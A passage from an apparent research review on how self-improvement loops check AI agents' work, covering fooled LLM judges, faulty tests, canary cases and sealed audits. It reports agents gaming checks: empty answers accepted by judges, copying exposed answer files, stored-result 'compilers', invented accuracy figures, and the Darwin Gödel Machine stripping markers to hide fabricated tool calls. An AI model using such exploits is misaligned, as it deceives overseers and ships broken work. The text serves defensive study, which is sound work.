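In 9 of the 37 configurations tested, the score stayed the same at all four levels of imbalance. All nine used the smallest of the three judge models, but so did 33 of the 37 configurations, so the count alone doesn't show that model size was the cause. A direct comparison on identical inputs is better evidence, because the small model's score stayed constant while the scores of both larger models changed with the imbalance. But with data from six tasks instead of three, even the small model's average score fell from 0.94 to 0.37 as the imbalance grew.

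Two simple tests can expose this problem:

- Delete the signal: remove the property that the judge is supposed to measure and see whether its scores change. If they don't, the judge is ignoring the property. Wang and Qi needed 40 calls to the model for this.
- Check the guarantees: send inputs that would get a different response if the system ignored a required setting. Three settings failed this test. For example, a company gateway silently dropped the required output format from each request.

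Wang and Qi recommend repeating the first test whenever the model, prompt or request format changes, because a judge can work in one setup and fail in another.

They fixed the diversity judge by restating its rule in numbers, limiting the score to at most 0.10 if one task supplies more than half of the examples. The judge followed this rule in all 30 runs, whereas it had never scored that low with the old wording. Wahi's limits on scores had not helped, possibly because his judge first had to find the memory leak itself. The diversity judge already had the relevant share in its input, so a line of ordinary code could have applied the same rule.

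### Do weaker judges pick worse changes?

Wang and Qi tested this with eight versions of the airline agent's prompt. Some were revisions proposed by the loop, and others were missing part of the instructions. To create verifiers of different strengths, they randomly flipped some of the reference check's verdicts. They used each verifier to score the versions on the training tasks and picked the one with the highest score. They then measured regret, which is how far that version's pass rate on separate test tasks fell below that of the version chosen without any flips.

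Regret stayed below half a percentage point down to a strength of 0.6, then rose to 1.6 points at 0.4 and 6.7 points at 0. The trend was in the expected direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The test set had only 20 tasks, and Wang and Qi estimate that they would have needed about 220. The prompts were also too similar for the choice to matter much, since even a random pick would lose only 6.9 points on average. A second experiment with retail tasks, whose prompts were even more similar, showed no trend.

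The negligible regret at strengths above 0.6 may not apply to real judges. Each version's training score combined 60 verdicts, so random flips largely cancelled out. The language model judge with a strength of 0.70 made the same mistakes in every run of a task, and these don't cancel unless they affect all versions equally.

Training experiments provide more direct evidence. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) trains models on generated code that has passed a filter. It changes the filter while keeping the training method fixed, and identifies the filter's precision (the share of accepted examples that are correct) as the cause of differences in training results. The table in the previous section lists the same quantity as the share of accepted changes that are good.

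### Answers with nothing in them

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a weakness they found by accident while training a model to answer questions. A language-model judge compared each answer with a reference answer, which should be one of the easier jobs for a judge because it only has to decide whether the two agree. But during one training run, the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had learned to write only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking these as correct.

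The researchers then gave ten such empty answers, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, to a range of judges. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them as answers to a set of factual and commonsense questions.

| Judge | Average over ten empty answers | Most successful empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
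| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The models in the table are no longer current, and the last two already did far better than the others, but they still made mistakes. On a second set of questions, o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time.

Larger judges were often easier to fool. A likely explanation, according to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), is that a judge may solve the question itself instead of assessing the response, and larger models do this more. Such a judge could see that its own answer matches the reference and accept a response that contains no answer. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the problem shrank substantially when they removed the question from the judge's prompt. Asking the judge to reason first or taking a majority vote over several verdicts didn't reliably help and sometimes made things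 worse. The verdicts tend to share the same error, so combining them doesn't remove it.

Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then trained new judges on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples. The smaller new judge accepted none of the ten empty answers on the first set of questions, although none of the ten had appeared in the added training data. It still agreed closely with human verdicts on normal answers. The larger one still accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time on the second set. Zhao and colleagues concentrated on the openings of solutions and left misleading phrases near the end to future work.

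The weakness matters for any gate with a learned judge because the original attack was unplanned and arose from ordinary training, much as Wahi's proposer came upon the favoured vocabulary. A deliberate attacker can search for attacks more efficiently. The survey describes JudgeDeceiver, which uses optimisation to write text that steers a judge's verdict.

### Failed work that looks successful

An agent's work is usually a long series of actions followed by a report. A judge that reads this record may accept the report as true. Suppose the airline's agent tells the customer that the refund has gone through, but the request failed. The conversation looks successful, and only the booking database shows that no refund was made.

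Checking the real outcome isn't always possible. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics* points out that on a live system, the check might require placing an order or issuing a refund. Designers then have to rely on a judge that reads the record, even though a false accept can hide a broken agent.

*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) covers agents that also work with images and video. It reports that the strongest judges were 62.9% to 72% accurate, and that the accuracy of reward models fell to near chance on material unlike their training data. In one study it covers, a report of success in the accompanying log misled judges about video clips of failed attempts.

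*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) reports a small pilot experiment comparing three ways to decide whether an agent's change to itself was an improvement: the agent's own judgment, the judgment of a stronger model that could see the exact edits and earlier verdicts, and an outside measurement. All three versions of the agent improved after the first change. The self-judging agent then kept accepting plausible changes that made it worse. Performance declined more slowly with the stronger judge and did not decline with the outside measurement.

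Under both model-based gates, a substantial share of accepted changes brought no gain or did harm. The pilot had only three repetitions per gate and used one open-ended task family. The third gate also had a built-in advantage, because it accepted changes using the same measurement that was used to score the result. It could not accept a change that lowered the score, regardless of the change's effects on anything not measured.

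### Training a model on work it has approved

So far, the judge has mostly decided whether to keep a piece of text or code, but a loop can also use a model's verdicts to retrain the model itself. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes an early example, Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which one model writes several answers to a question, scores them, and then trains on pairs of its best- and worst-scoring answers. Later methods also train the model's judging, though many still depend on people for things such as the questions, the initial training or the format of the verdicts.

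*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes a loop in which a small model answers questions and a verifier accepts or rejects each answer. A stronger model replaces the rejected answers, and the small model trains on the replacements. The paper explains that this training removes only the errors that the verifier can detect.

Suppose the small model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and the verifier accepts all 80 correct answers along with 6 of the wrong ones. If training fixes the 14 detected errors and changes nothing else, the model improves from 80 correct answers to 94. But the verifier now accepts all 100 answers, so it can't guide further progress. By the formula above, its strength has fallen from 0.81 to 0, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

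This example also shows a limit to one of Wang and Qi's recommendations. Where no program can serve as the reference, they suggest labelling a balanced set of runs once and having the judge score that set again whenever its model or settings change. That would reveal a change in the judge, but not this loss of strength, because the old runs still contain the errors that the agent no longer makes. To detect the loss, someone has to label new work by the current agent.

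Training can also change how confident a model is in its answers. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained a model on its own answers to 3,000 questions. Its accuracy stayed about the same, but its confidence kept rising, including in its wrong answers. But a gentler procedure, with a single pass over the model's unaltered answers, caused no such drift in five rounds.

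A model's growing confidence matters if the loop uses that confidence to filter answers. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that, in the theoretical setting they analyse, filtering by a model's own confidence can prevent collapse, the progressive decline of models trained on their predecessors' output. In practice, a filter that keeps every answer above 90% confidence would let more wrong answers through as the model became more certain. A filter that keeps the most confident tenth of answers should be less affected, because in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

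### Where self-judging has helped

Self-judging works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* describes models that trained successfully on their own verdicts, without reference answers, on two kinds of problem. One was Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination can take many attempts, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic. The other was integrals from a student competition at MIT, where one can check an answer by differentiating it. Formal verification also confirmed the models' progress. However, a short program could have checked the answers to both kinds of problem, so the results provide little evidence about tasks such as writing, for which designers need a learned judge.

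A model's verdicts can also be useful when they are only somewhat better than chance. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses one small model to solve logic puzzles and check the solutions. The model judges each solution several times, and the loop uses only those on which enough verdicts agree. The verdicts became more accurate as this requirement got stricter. Repeated voting helps here because a small model's errors are partly random. It had failed against the empty answers because the judges were consistently wrong about them.

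A model needs more than good judgment to improve. *S3Gym* (2026) compares the scores that seven models gave their own moves in games with the rewards they received, across 98 runs. The models could often tell whether a move was useful, but they misjudged how useful it was, especially when the outcome depended on an opponent or on hidden rules. Models that judged more accurately didn't improve more, and the correlation was weak and slightly negative (−0.23). An agent also has to turn its judgments into better strategies, and the models differed in how well they did that.

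Self-training may mostly make a model more reliable at things it can already do. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compared models trained on their own filtered answers with models trained on an external teacher's answers, under otherwise equal conditions. Among problems that the original model rarely solved, the self-trained models newly solved zero to two per run, while the teacher-trained models newly solved 8 to 11. Every problem that a self-trained model newly solved on its first attempt was one the original model could already solve given enough attempts, though only nine problems provide useful evidence on this point.

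Other systems use self-judging alongside an outside check. *AudioRSI* (2026) trains a model that reasons about sound recordings, using the score

total = outcome + α × self-critique

The outcome term depends on whether the final answer is correct, and the self-critique term depends on how the model compares its own lines of reasoning. If both terms range from 0 to 1 and α is below 1, a wrong answer can never score higher than a correct one, however highly the model rates its reasoning. The self-critique then only decides between answers that are equally correct, though its errors can still favour bad reasoning among them.

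A judge's written comments can be more useful than its verdict. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that learns to use websites by reviewing its past attempts. A judge separates real successes from lucky ones and writes down what went wrong in the failures. When the researchers replaced the judge with the benchmark's official pass-or-fail labels, success rates fell on all five websites, by 1.8 to 8.5 percentage points. The agent also lost the written comments, so the drop doesn't show that the judge's verdicts were more accurate than the labels. The largest drop was on a map website where the correct answer to many tasks is that nothing matches the request. An agent that searches thoroughly and one that gives up early can both answer "none" and receive the same passing label.

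## Tests and measured scores as the check, and how they fail

The map website's official label passes any right answer, regardless of how the agent reached it, and every executable check has a similar limit. An executable check is a program that runs or inspects the agent's work and compares what it finds with a rule or a stored answer. A pass shows only that the work matched that rule or answer on the inputs used. A gate can rely on the check less when the comparison misses more of a change's true value.

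### What a pass establishes

| Check | What goes in | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | A changed file, prompt or output | The text has a valid form | Whether it does anything useful |
| Type check | Code with declared types | The code uses amounts as amounts and dates as dates | Whether the amounts and dates are right |
| Unit test | One function, some inputs and the expected results | Those inputs give those results | Other inputs, and how the function works with the rest |
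| Hidden tests | Finished work and cases the agent hasn't seen | The work handles cases the agent couldn't fit directly | Anything the hidden cases miss |
| Final database state | The database after the run and the correct one | The records ended up right | Anything that leaves no record |
| Numerical evaluator | A program or object to measure | The measured number | Whether that number is what the designers want |

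Suppose the refund agent's loop rewrites the function that calculates a passenger's refund. A parser catches a missing bracket, and a type checker catches a date in place of an amount. A unit test catches a function that returns the full 200 euros for a ticket with a 50-euro cancellation fee. The function can pass all of these checks while the agent pays the wrong passenger. Comparing the final booking database with the correct one catches that mistake, but it can also reject good work if, for example, the agent added a harmless note to the booking.

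A self-improvement loop needs parsing checks, even though they look trivial. Wahi describes a prompt change that made an agent return a list of findings where the scoring program expected a single record. The findings were correct, but the program crashed on the new format, so a good change could score zero. His system now applies each change provisionally and confirms that the prompt still parses and asks for the same output format.

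Checks on outcomes take more work to build, because someone has to record what happened. The pilot experiment in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* gives a reason to build them anyway. Its agent called all 54 changes improvements, although 56% of them brought no measured gain or made things worse. Even with the strongest model-based judge, 44% of the accepted changes were regressions. On a second task, where the agent's output showed whether it had succeeded, the same judge accepted no regressions. The judge's errors on the first task seem to have come more from lack of access to the outcome than from lack of skill, although the pilot is too small to settle the point.

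### AlphaEvolve and its evaluators

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind that relies on numerical evaluators, has produced some of the best-known results of this kind of search. It mostly improves solutions to outside problems instead of its own code, but its loop has the same parts as that of a system that changes itself. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve* that the user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes a function that runs a candidate and returns one or more numbers to maximise. In each round, the system draws a parent program and several other past programs from a database and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model proposes an edit, the evaluator runs the edited program, and the result goes into the database. The check is external, but its scores are not hidden from the model.

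Evaluating one candidate can take around 100 hours of computing time, so users can arrange the tests in stages of increasing difficulty. A candidate moves to the next stage only if it does well enough on the earlier ones.

Mathematics suits this method because a short program can often check an answer exactly. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, give the example of a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no closed loop of three or four links. A program checks a proposed network by confirming that no two linked points share a neighbour and that no two points share more than one. There are only 1,225 pairs of points, so the check takes a fraction of a second. A pass proves that the network obeys the rules and has the stated number of links, but it doesn't rule out a valid network with more links.

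With evaluators like this, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, from using Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice, and had stood for 56 years. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also sped up the training of the language model it runs on, a modest form of self-improvement. Novikov and colleagues note that the method can't be used for tasks that need experiments by hand. Users can also add a language model's grade for qualities such as simplicity, which brings a learned judge's errors back into the score.

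The same search also found flaws in its evaluators. Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and report what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which it exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One source of loopholes was the practice of checking a condition at separate points when it has to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never fall below zero between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

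f(x) = 1 − 3 × sin²(10πx)

equals 1 at every tested point and falls to −2 halfway between them. A person would hardly write such a function by accident, but a search that scores better by dipping below zero will tend to find one.

A designer can sometimes close such a gap with a little more mathematics. If the function's slope never exceeds 10, its value can't drop by more than 0.5 between a tested point and the nearest midpoint. An evaluator that enforces this slope limit and requires a value of at least 0.5 at every tested point guarantees that the function never falls below zero. The function above fails this check because its slope reaches 94.

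The evaluator also has to guide the search, which can conflict with checking the answer strictly. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues could have scored each arrangement by counting the cylinders that touch. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better because it rewards an arrangement for getting closer to a solution. But an arrangement in which the cylinders almost touch scores nearly as well as a solution, so an exact check is needed to decide whether the problem is solved.

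The researchers also wanted a construction that works for all prime numbers, and they scored candidates on a range of primes. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve reproduced a published construction and then slightly improved its score with tricks that happened to work for small primes. The higher average over the tested primes was not evidence of a better general construction.

Writing a good evaluator can take longer than it first seems. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions. Both can be true, because users often learn what they forgot to specify only when the search returns a useless result that satisfies the evaluator.

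### Tests that reject correct work

The tests behind a software benchmark can be wrong even after people have checked them. Human engineers had screened the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for quality. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 of them that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The rate is probably lower among the other 362, which models solved more often. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

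A test that accepts only one of several correct solutions rewards an agent for guessing which one. A change that makes the agent favor that solution raises its score without making the agent any better.

Wahi's contract suites had a similar fault in a scoring formula. To check whether an agent had quoted the right passage, the program calculated

overlap = words in both quotations / words in either quotation

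and passed the answer if the overlap was at least 0.5. Suppose the reference quotes a clause of 60 words and the agent quotes only the 24 words that matter. The overlap is 24/60, or 0.4, and the answer fails, although a human reviewer would accept it. A loop that optimises this score will teach the agent to quote more text than anyone needs.

### Wrong labels and faulty scoring code

A deterministic check makes the same mistakes every time, so running it again doesn't reveal them. In one of Wahi's suites, human reviewers had marked whether contract clauses were violations, and a program converted their decisions into labels. The program looked for specific text in the accompanying data and recorded "no violation" whenever that text was missing, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. A contract that lacked mandatory tax clauses was therefore labeled compliant.

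The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the check scored the report as a false alarm. The loop then tried to fix this supposed error by deleting the tax rules from the agent's prompt, and the agent's score went up. In a one-off evaluation, the wrong label would have made the agent lose credit for one case, but in the loop it led to the removal of a skill the agent already had.

Scoring code can also cause a check to accept a bad change, even when the labels are correct. In an early version of Wahi's loop for improving the code-quality judge, the proposer replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the scoring code recorded each missing rating as a 3. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the gate accepted the placeholder as the best candidate. A person found the problem during an audit.

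A constant 3 did well because it is the middle of a five-point scale. If experts rate three programs 2, 3 and 4, a judge that is always one point too generous has an average error of 1, while the constant's is 0.67, even though the judge ranks the programs correctly and the constant can't rank them at all. Checking whether scores differ between good and bad code would have exposed the empty guide. So would counting a missing rating as a failure, which engineers call failing closed because a fault then blocks the change instead of letting it through.

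### Exposed answers and canary cases

Correct labels don't work as a check if the agent can read them. In Wahi's early runs, agents worked in folders that still held results from previous evaluations, including the expected answers. On the contract-analysis suite, agents that found these files passed all 47 cases. In a cleaned environment without tools, the same agent passed 32 (68.1%).

The exposed answers may not explain the whole difference in scores. Removing tools can itself lower a score, and Wahi had to add an instruction to stop some agents from trying to use the removed tools. Still, the agents clearly copied, because one wrote in its reasoning that it would output the expected text exactly. On six suites, runs with exposed answers always scored 100%, so a gate could not use those scores to choose among candidates. Clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

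A mistake in the test set exposed the copying. One of the 47 cases required the agent to report a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a serious violation. Reading the contract would not lead to that answer, so an agent that wasn't copying could pass at most 46 cases. Wahi now adds such cases deliberately and calls them canary cases. In computer security, a canary is a password or similar credential that nobody has any reason to use, so any use of it reveals an intruder. When an agent passes a canary case, his system starts an audit and accepts no change until the audit is finished.

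A canary case works regardless of how the answers leaked, but it is less likely to catch an agent that copies fewer of them. An agent that copies a random quarter of the answers has a 25% chance of passing a single canary and a 94% chance of passing at least one of ten. An agent could also recognise the canaries and fail them on purpose, though Wahi hasn't seen this happen.

A canary's expected answer also has to be hard to guess, since an honest agent would pass a yes-or-no canary about half the time. The proposer mustn't receive the canary in its list of failed cases either. Otherwise the proposer may try to fix the failure by telling the agent to report full stops, which would make the agent worse and set off a false alarm.

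### Passing the visible tests without doing the task

An agent can also game tests without seeing the answers to hidden ones or touching the scoring code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens when coding agents build whole programs from a written specification. Its 30 tasks range from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can run a set of visible tests, each of which covers one feature. A hidden set combines those features as a real user would. The reward hacking gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

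In one task, the coding agent had to build a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions. A search program called AIDE ran the agent repeatedly and built on the versions that passed the largest number of visible tests. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but a later one was a 2,900-line table that returned stored results for the visible test programs.

| Version | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
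|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 53% | 43% |
| Stored results | 97% | 0% |

AIDE selected the table because it did better than the unfinished compiler on the visible tests, which checked only whether a known program gave a known result. The tests had worked as designed, and nobody had tampered with them.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote each feature separately and the parts didn't work together. One database program passed all its visible tests, which covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time. But it passed only 35% of the hidden tests because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.

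"Reward hacking" seems too strong a name for this second pattern. The hidden tests are harder, so an honest but mediocre programmer would also do worse on them. Weaker models have larger gaps, but lack of skill explains that just as well as reward hacking does. The cause matters little for a gate, though, because either way it accepts a program that doesn't work.

Gaps were larger on bigger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explains only about a fifth of the variation. Longer searches didn't remove the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. Zhao and colleagues also compared AIDE with two simpler strategies, always continuing from the latest version and keeping the best version so far. None of the three was reliably safer. Keeping the best version produced the largest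 gap with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while AIDE produced the largest with OpenCode, an open-source agent.

### How often agents take shortcuts

SpecBench compares scores, so it can't tell how an agent got them. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, recorded every command and file access instead, and counted how often 13 models took a shortcut. The tasks cover work such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code. An honest solution always exists. A program outside the agent's environment calculates the correct result, and a separate set of rules searches the record for six kinds of exploit:

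- using answers found in nearby files
- altering the scoring code
- skipping required steps or inventing their results
- satisfying a format check without the content
- fitting the work to the visible cases
- disrupting the evaluation itself

In one example, an agent had to train a prediction model and report its accuracy. The agent worked out that the visible check tested only for the right files and number formats, so it submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures. The submission passed that check, and only recalculating the accuracy on hidden data revealed that the figures were false.

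The table shows how often some of the models took a shortcut. The harder versions of the tasks have the same shortcuts, but solving them honestly takes more work, with a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

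A model's success rate does not show how often it takes shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the standard tasks and o3 completed 87.9%, yet o3 took shortcuts far more often. The shortcut rate rose on the harder versions for all 13 models, so the general pattern is fairly convincing, but the rise for a single model such as Claude Opus 4.5 could be chance. Thaman gave each model 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of up to seven tasks. He counted each chain as one observation, but counted every step of a separate task as one. Steps of the same task probably resemble one another, so the reported intervals probably understate the uncertainty. None of the models is current, and newer ones may behave differently.

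DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model. V3, trained mainly on examples, took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, took them in 13.9%. Their training differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference. If it did, a loop that retrains a model's weights by rewarding it for passing tests may also be training it to look for the tests' weaknesses.

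Thaman changed the environment by restricting which files agents could read, protecting the scoring code, verifying each step and rejecting badly formed output. Across all models, these changes cut the shortcut rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. They stop the shortcuts that the rules can detect, but any undetected shortcut is counted as honest work both before and after the changes.

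Asking agents to behave well seems to help much less. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks and found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven agents. Prompts that drew attention to whether a result was valid lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. The rate is much higher than Thaman's, but he planted no shortcuts and copied the usual layout of public benchmarks. Both rates are specific to the agents and environments tested, so a designer cannot use either to predict how often an agent will cheat in another loop.

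A score can depend heavily on how cheating is counted. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. The estimate comes from a curve fitted to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. If cheating turns many of the longest tasks into successes, the curve falls to 50% only at lengths far beyond METR's longest tasks. METR says the June figures are not robust, and it considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. A gate that compared two versions of such a model could accept or reject the newer one depending on how cheating was scored.

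### Strengthening the tests

Several of the remedies software engineers use for test suites that miss faults also work for gates. One is property-based testing, in which the designer writes a rule that every answer must obey, and a program generates thousands of inputs to look for a violation. For the refund function, one rule could be that a refund never exceeds the price paid, and another that sending the same request twice doesn't produce two refunds. The agent can't find the right answer for each case because the test doesn't store it.

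The chance of catching a fault depends on how often the generated inputs trigger it:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of inputs that trigger it)^number of inputs

If one input in 1,000 triggers the fault, testing 100 inputs catches it 10% of the time, and testing 3,000 catches it 95% of the time. More inputs don't help if the rules are too weak. A function that always returns a refund of zero satisfies both rules above, so the designer also has to add a rule that a fully refundable ticket gives back its full price.

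When writing complete rules is too hard, a program that already does the job can serve as a reference. In differential testing, the tester runs the reference and the program under test on the same new inputs and investigates every difference. The table of stored compiler results would have failed on new test programs, because it didn't contain their results. But the agent must not have access to the reference, or it can return the reference's answers. Any fault in the reference also becomes part of the check.

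In a self-improvement loop, the incumbent can sometimes be used as the reference. This works for changes that shouldn't affect the results, such as making a function faster, but not for changes meant to correct the incumbent's mistakes, because every correction would show up as a difference.

A reference solution can also show that a set of tests is fair, in the sense that an agent can satisfy them all together. SpecBench includes one for every task, and it passes all the visible and hidden tests. This rules out impossible demands like the one about the full stop, but not the fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where tests accept one correct solution and reject another. To find such tests, someone has to write several different correct solutions and run the tests on each.

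Mutation testing checks how well tests detect faults. A program plants small faults in working code, one at a time, and records how many make at least one test fail. Suppose the airline gives refunds up to and including 24 hours before departure, and the planted fault excludes the exact 24-hour mark. If all tests still pass, none of them checks that boundary. If 4 of 40 planted faults don't change what the code does, and the tests catch 27 of the other 36, the suite detects 75%. Planted faults are usually simple, so a high percentage doesn't mean that the suite will catch faults in the stranger programs that a long search produces.

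Designers can test a whole gate the same way, by submitting changes it should reject. Wahi's empty scoring guide and the table of compiler results would both make good test cases. A gate that accepts either has a fault in its scoring, however well it has handled ordinary changes.

Showing an agent stronger tests doesn't always lead it to write better programs. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set while keeping the hidden set the same. For the database task, the gap between visible and hidden test scores shrank from 35 percentage points to 9, because the agent could now see which combinations failed and repair them. The gap grew by 25 points for the compiler and hardly changed for several other tasks. The researchers suggest that the compiler's parts depend on one another so closely that a change made to pass one test often makes another fail. The agent could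 see from the added tests what the compiler was missing but couldn't build it.

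## Keeping the check outside the agent's reach

Strengthening a test doesn't help if the agent controls the evidence the test uses. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own code, ran into this problem in a side experiment on invented tool results. When its input grew very long, the language model inside the agent sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its output instead of running the tool. In one log, it reported six passing unit tests that it had never run. Sakana AI explains that such logs became part of the agent's later input, so it treated the invented results as real.

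The developers asked the system to fix this and wrote a program to score its progress. When the agent used a tool, its code added special markers to the record of the call. If the model wrote those markers itself, the program counted a fabricated tool call. Each new agent worked on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn one point for avoiding fabrications and, only if it earned that point, a second for using tools in every call to the model, so a perfect average was 2.

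In a run of 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 with a partial repair that removed invented tool calls from the model's output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes because it had stopped adding the markers to the record, although its instructions prohibited changing them. The program then found no markers in the model's text and reported no fabrications, even though the problem remained. A comment in the new code described the edit as a move to a structured format, so a hurried reviewer could easily have approved it.

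The scoring program was deterministic, and the developers hid it from the agent during self-modification because they saw more cheating when it was visible. The agent cheated without touching the program, by deleting markers from the program's input, which it could do because its own code produced them. A safer design would run the tools on a separate system that keeps its own record of every call. The scoring program could then compare the model's claims with that record, and deleting markers would not help the agent. The developers discovered the deletion only because the archive stores every change, so they could read the edit afterwards.

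### Agents that write their own tests

An agent has even more control over the evidence if it writes the tests itself. Designers often allow this because nobody can write a new specification after every change, and an agent that is still working out how to do a task needs some way to find its mistakes. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* measures the consequences in five Atari games. The agents wrote an ordinary program to choose the moves, rather than retraining a model, and a file of tests for that program. In each of ten rounds, the agent read the program, the tests and their results, then submitted new versions of the program and tests.

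To measure real performance separately, each final program played 30 complete games that the agent never saw. These games behaved a little differently from the agent's practice games, for example by sometimes repeating the previous move. Seven models each played five games, for 35 combinations. The final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests in all 35, but in 15 of them it played worse than random button presses.

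Six of those 15 nearly tied with random play. They lost every point at Pong and scored −21, while random play scores −20.7. Most of the other nine are clearer failures. GPT-5.5's program for the submarine game Seaquest scored a perfect 1.00 on its own tests but 0 in the game, compared with 68.4 for random play.

Some agents never found a good way to play, and their tests were too weak to reveal it. Others found a good strategy and then lost it. In one run of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached a real score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while passing nearly all of its own tests throughout. Losing a good strategy is the worse failure for a self-improvement loop, because the agent already had a better version and replaced it.

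The altered rules in the hidden games probably account for part of the gap. An agent can't write a test for a change it doesn't know about, and its tests may have been reasonable for the game it practised on. Real use also differs from practice, so the comparison is relevant to a gate, but it doesn't show how many of the tests were bad even for the practice game.

### What the agent's evidence can't settle

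A better gate might still be able to work out the truth from the agent's files, tests and reports. The same paper gives a limit on how well any gate can do this:

false-reject rate + false-accept rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance

Here a good change is one that doesn't make the agent worse, and a bad change is one that does. The total variation distance measures how much the gate's evidence differs between good and bad changes. It is the largest difference between the probability that a good change produces some piece of evidence and the probability that a bad one does. It is 0 if the evidence looks the same for both and 1 if the evidence always distinguishes them.

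The gate accepts good changes with probability 1 minus the false-reject rate, and bad ones with probability equal to the false-accept rate. Because the gate decides from the evidence, these two probabilities can differ by at most the total variation distance. Rearranging this bound gives the inequality.

Suppose 90% of good changes and 80% of bad ones pass all the agent's tests, and the gate has no other information. The distance is 0.1, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.9. Accepting every change that passes would reject 10% of good changes and accept 80% of bad ones. Making the gate stricter would raise the first error rate by at least as much as it lowered the second. A gate that relies on a hidden test that 90% of good changes and only 20% of bad ones pass has error rates of 10% and 20%, a total of 0.3.

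The limit applies to a strong language model as much as to a simple rule if both see the same evidence. An agent's own tests can still be useful, since good tests would increase the distance. An outside test adds nothing if good and bad changes pass it equally often, whatever the other evidence is. Designers usually don't know the distance for their own system, and to estimate it they need changes whose real effects they have measured.

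### A sealed audit

The researchers' solution is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL, where "exogenous" means that the evidence comes from outside the agent. The agent can keep writing tests and using them to find mistakes, but those tests no longer decide what the system keeps. One round works as follows:

1. The agent submits a new program and new tests. If they fail basic validity checks, the gate rejects them.
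2. The gate runs the agent's tests and records the score for later analysis only.
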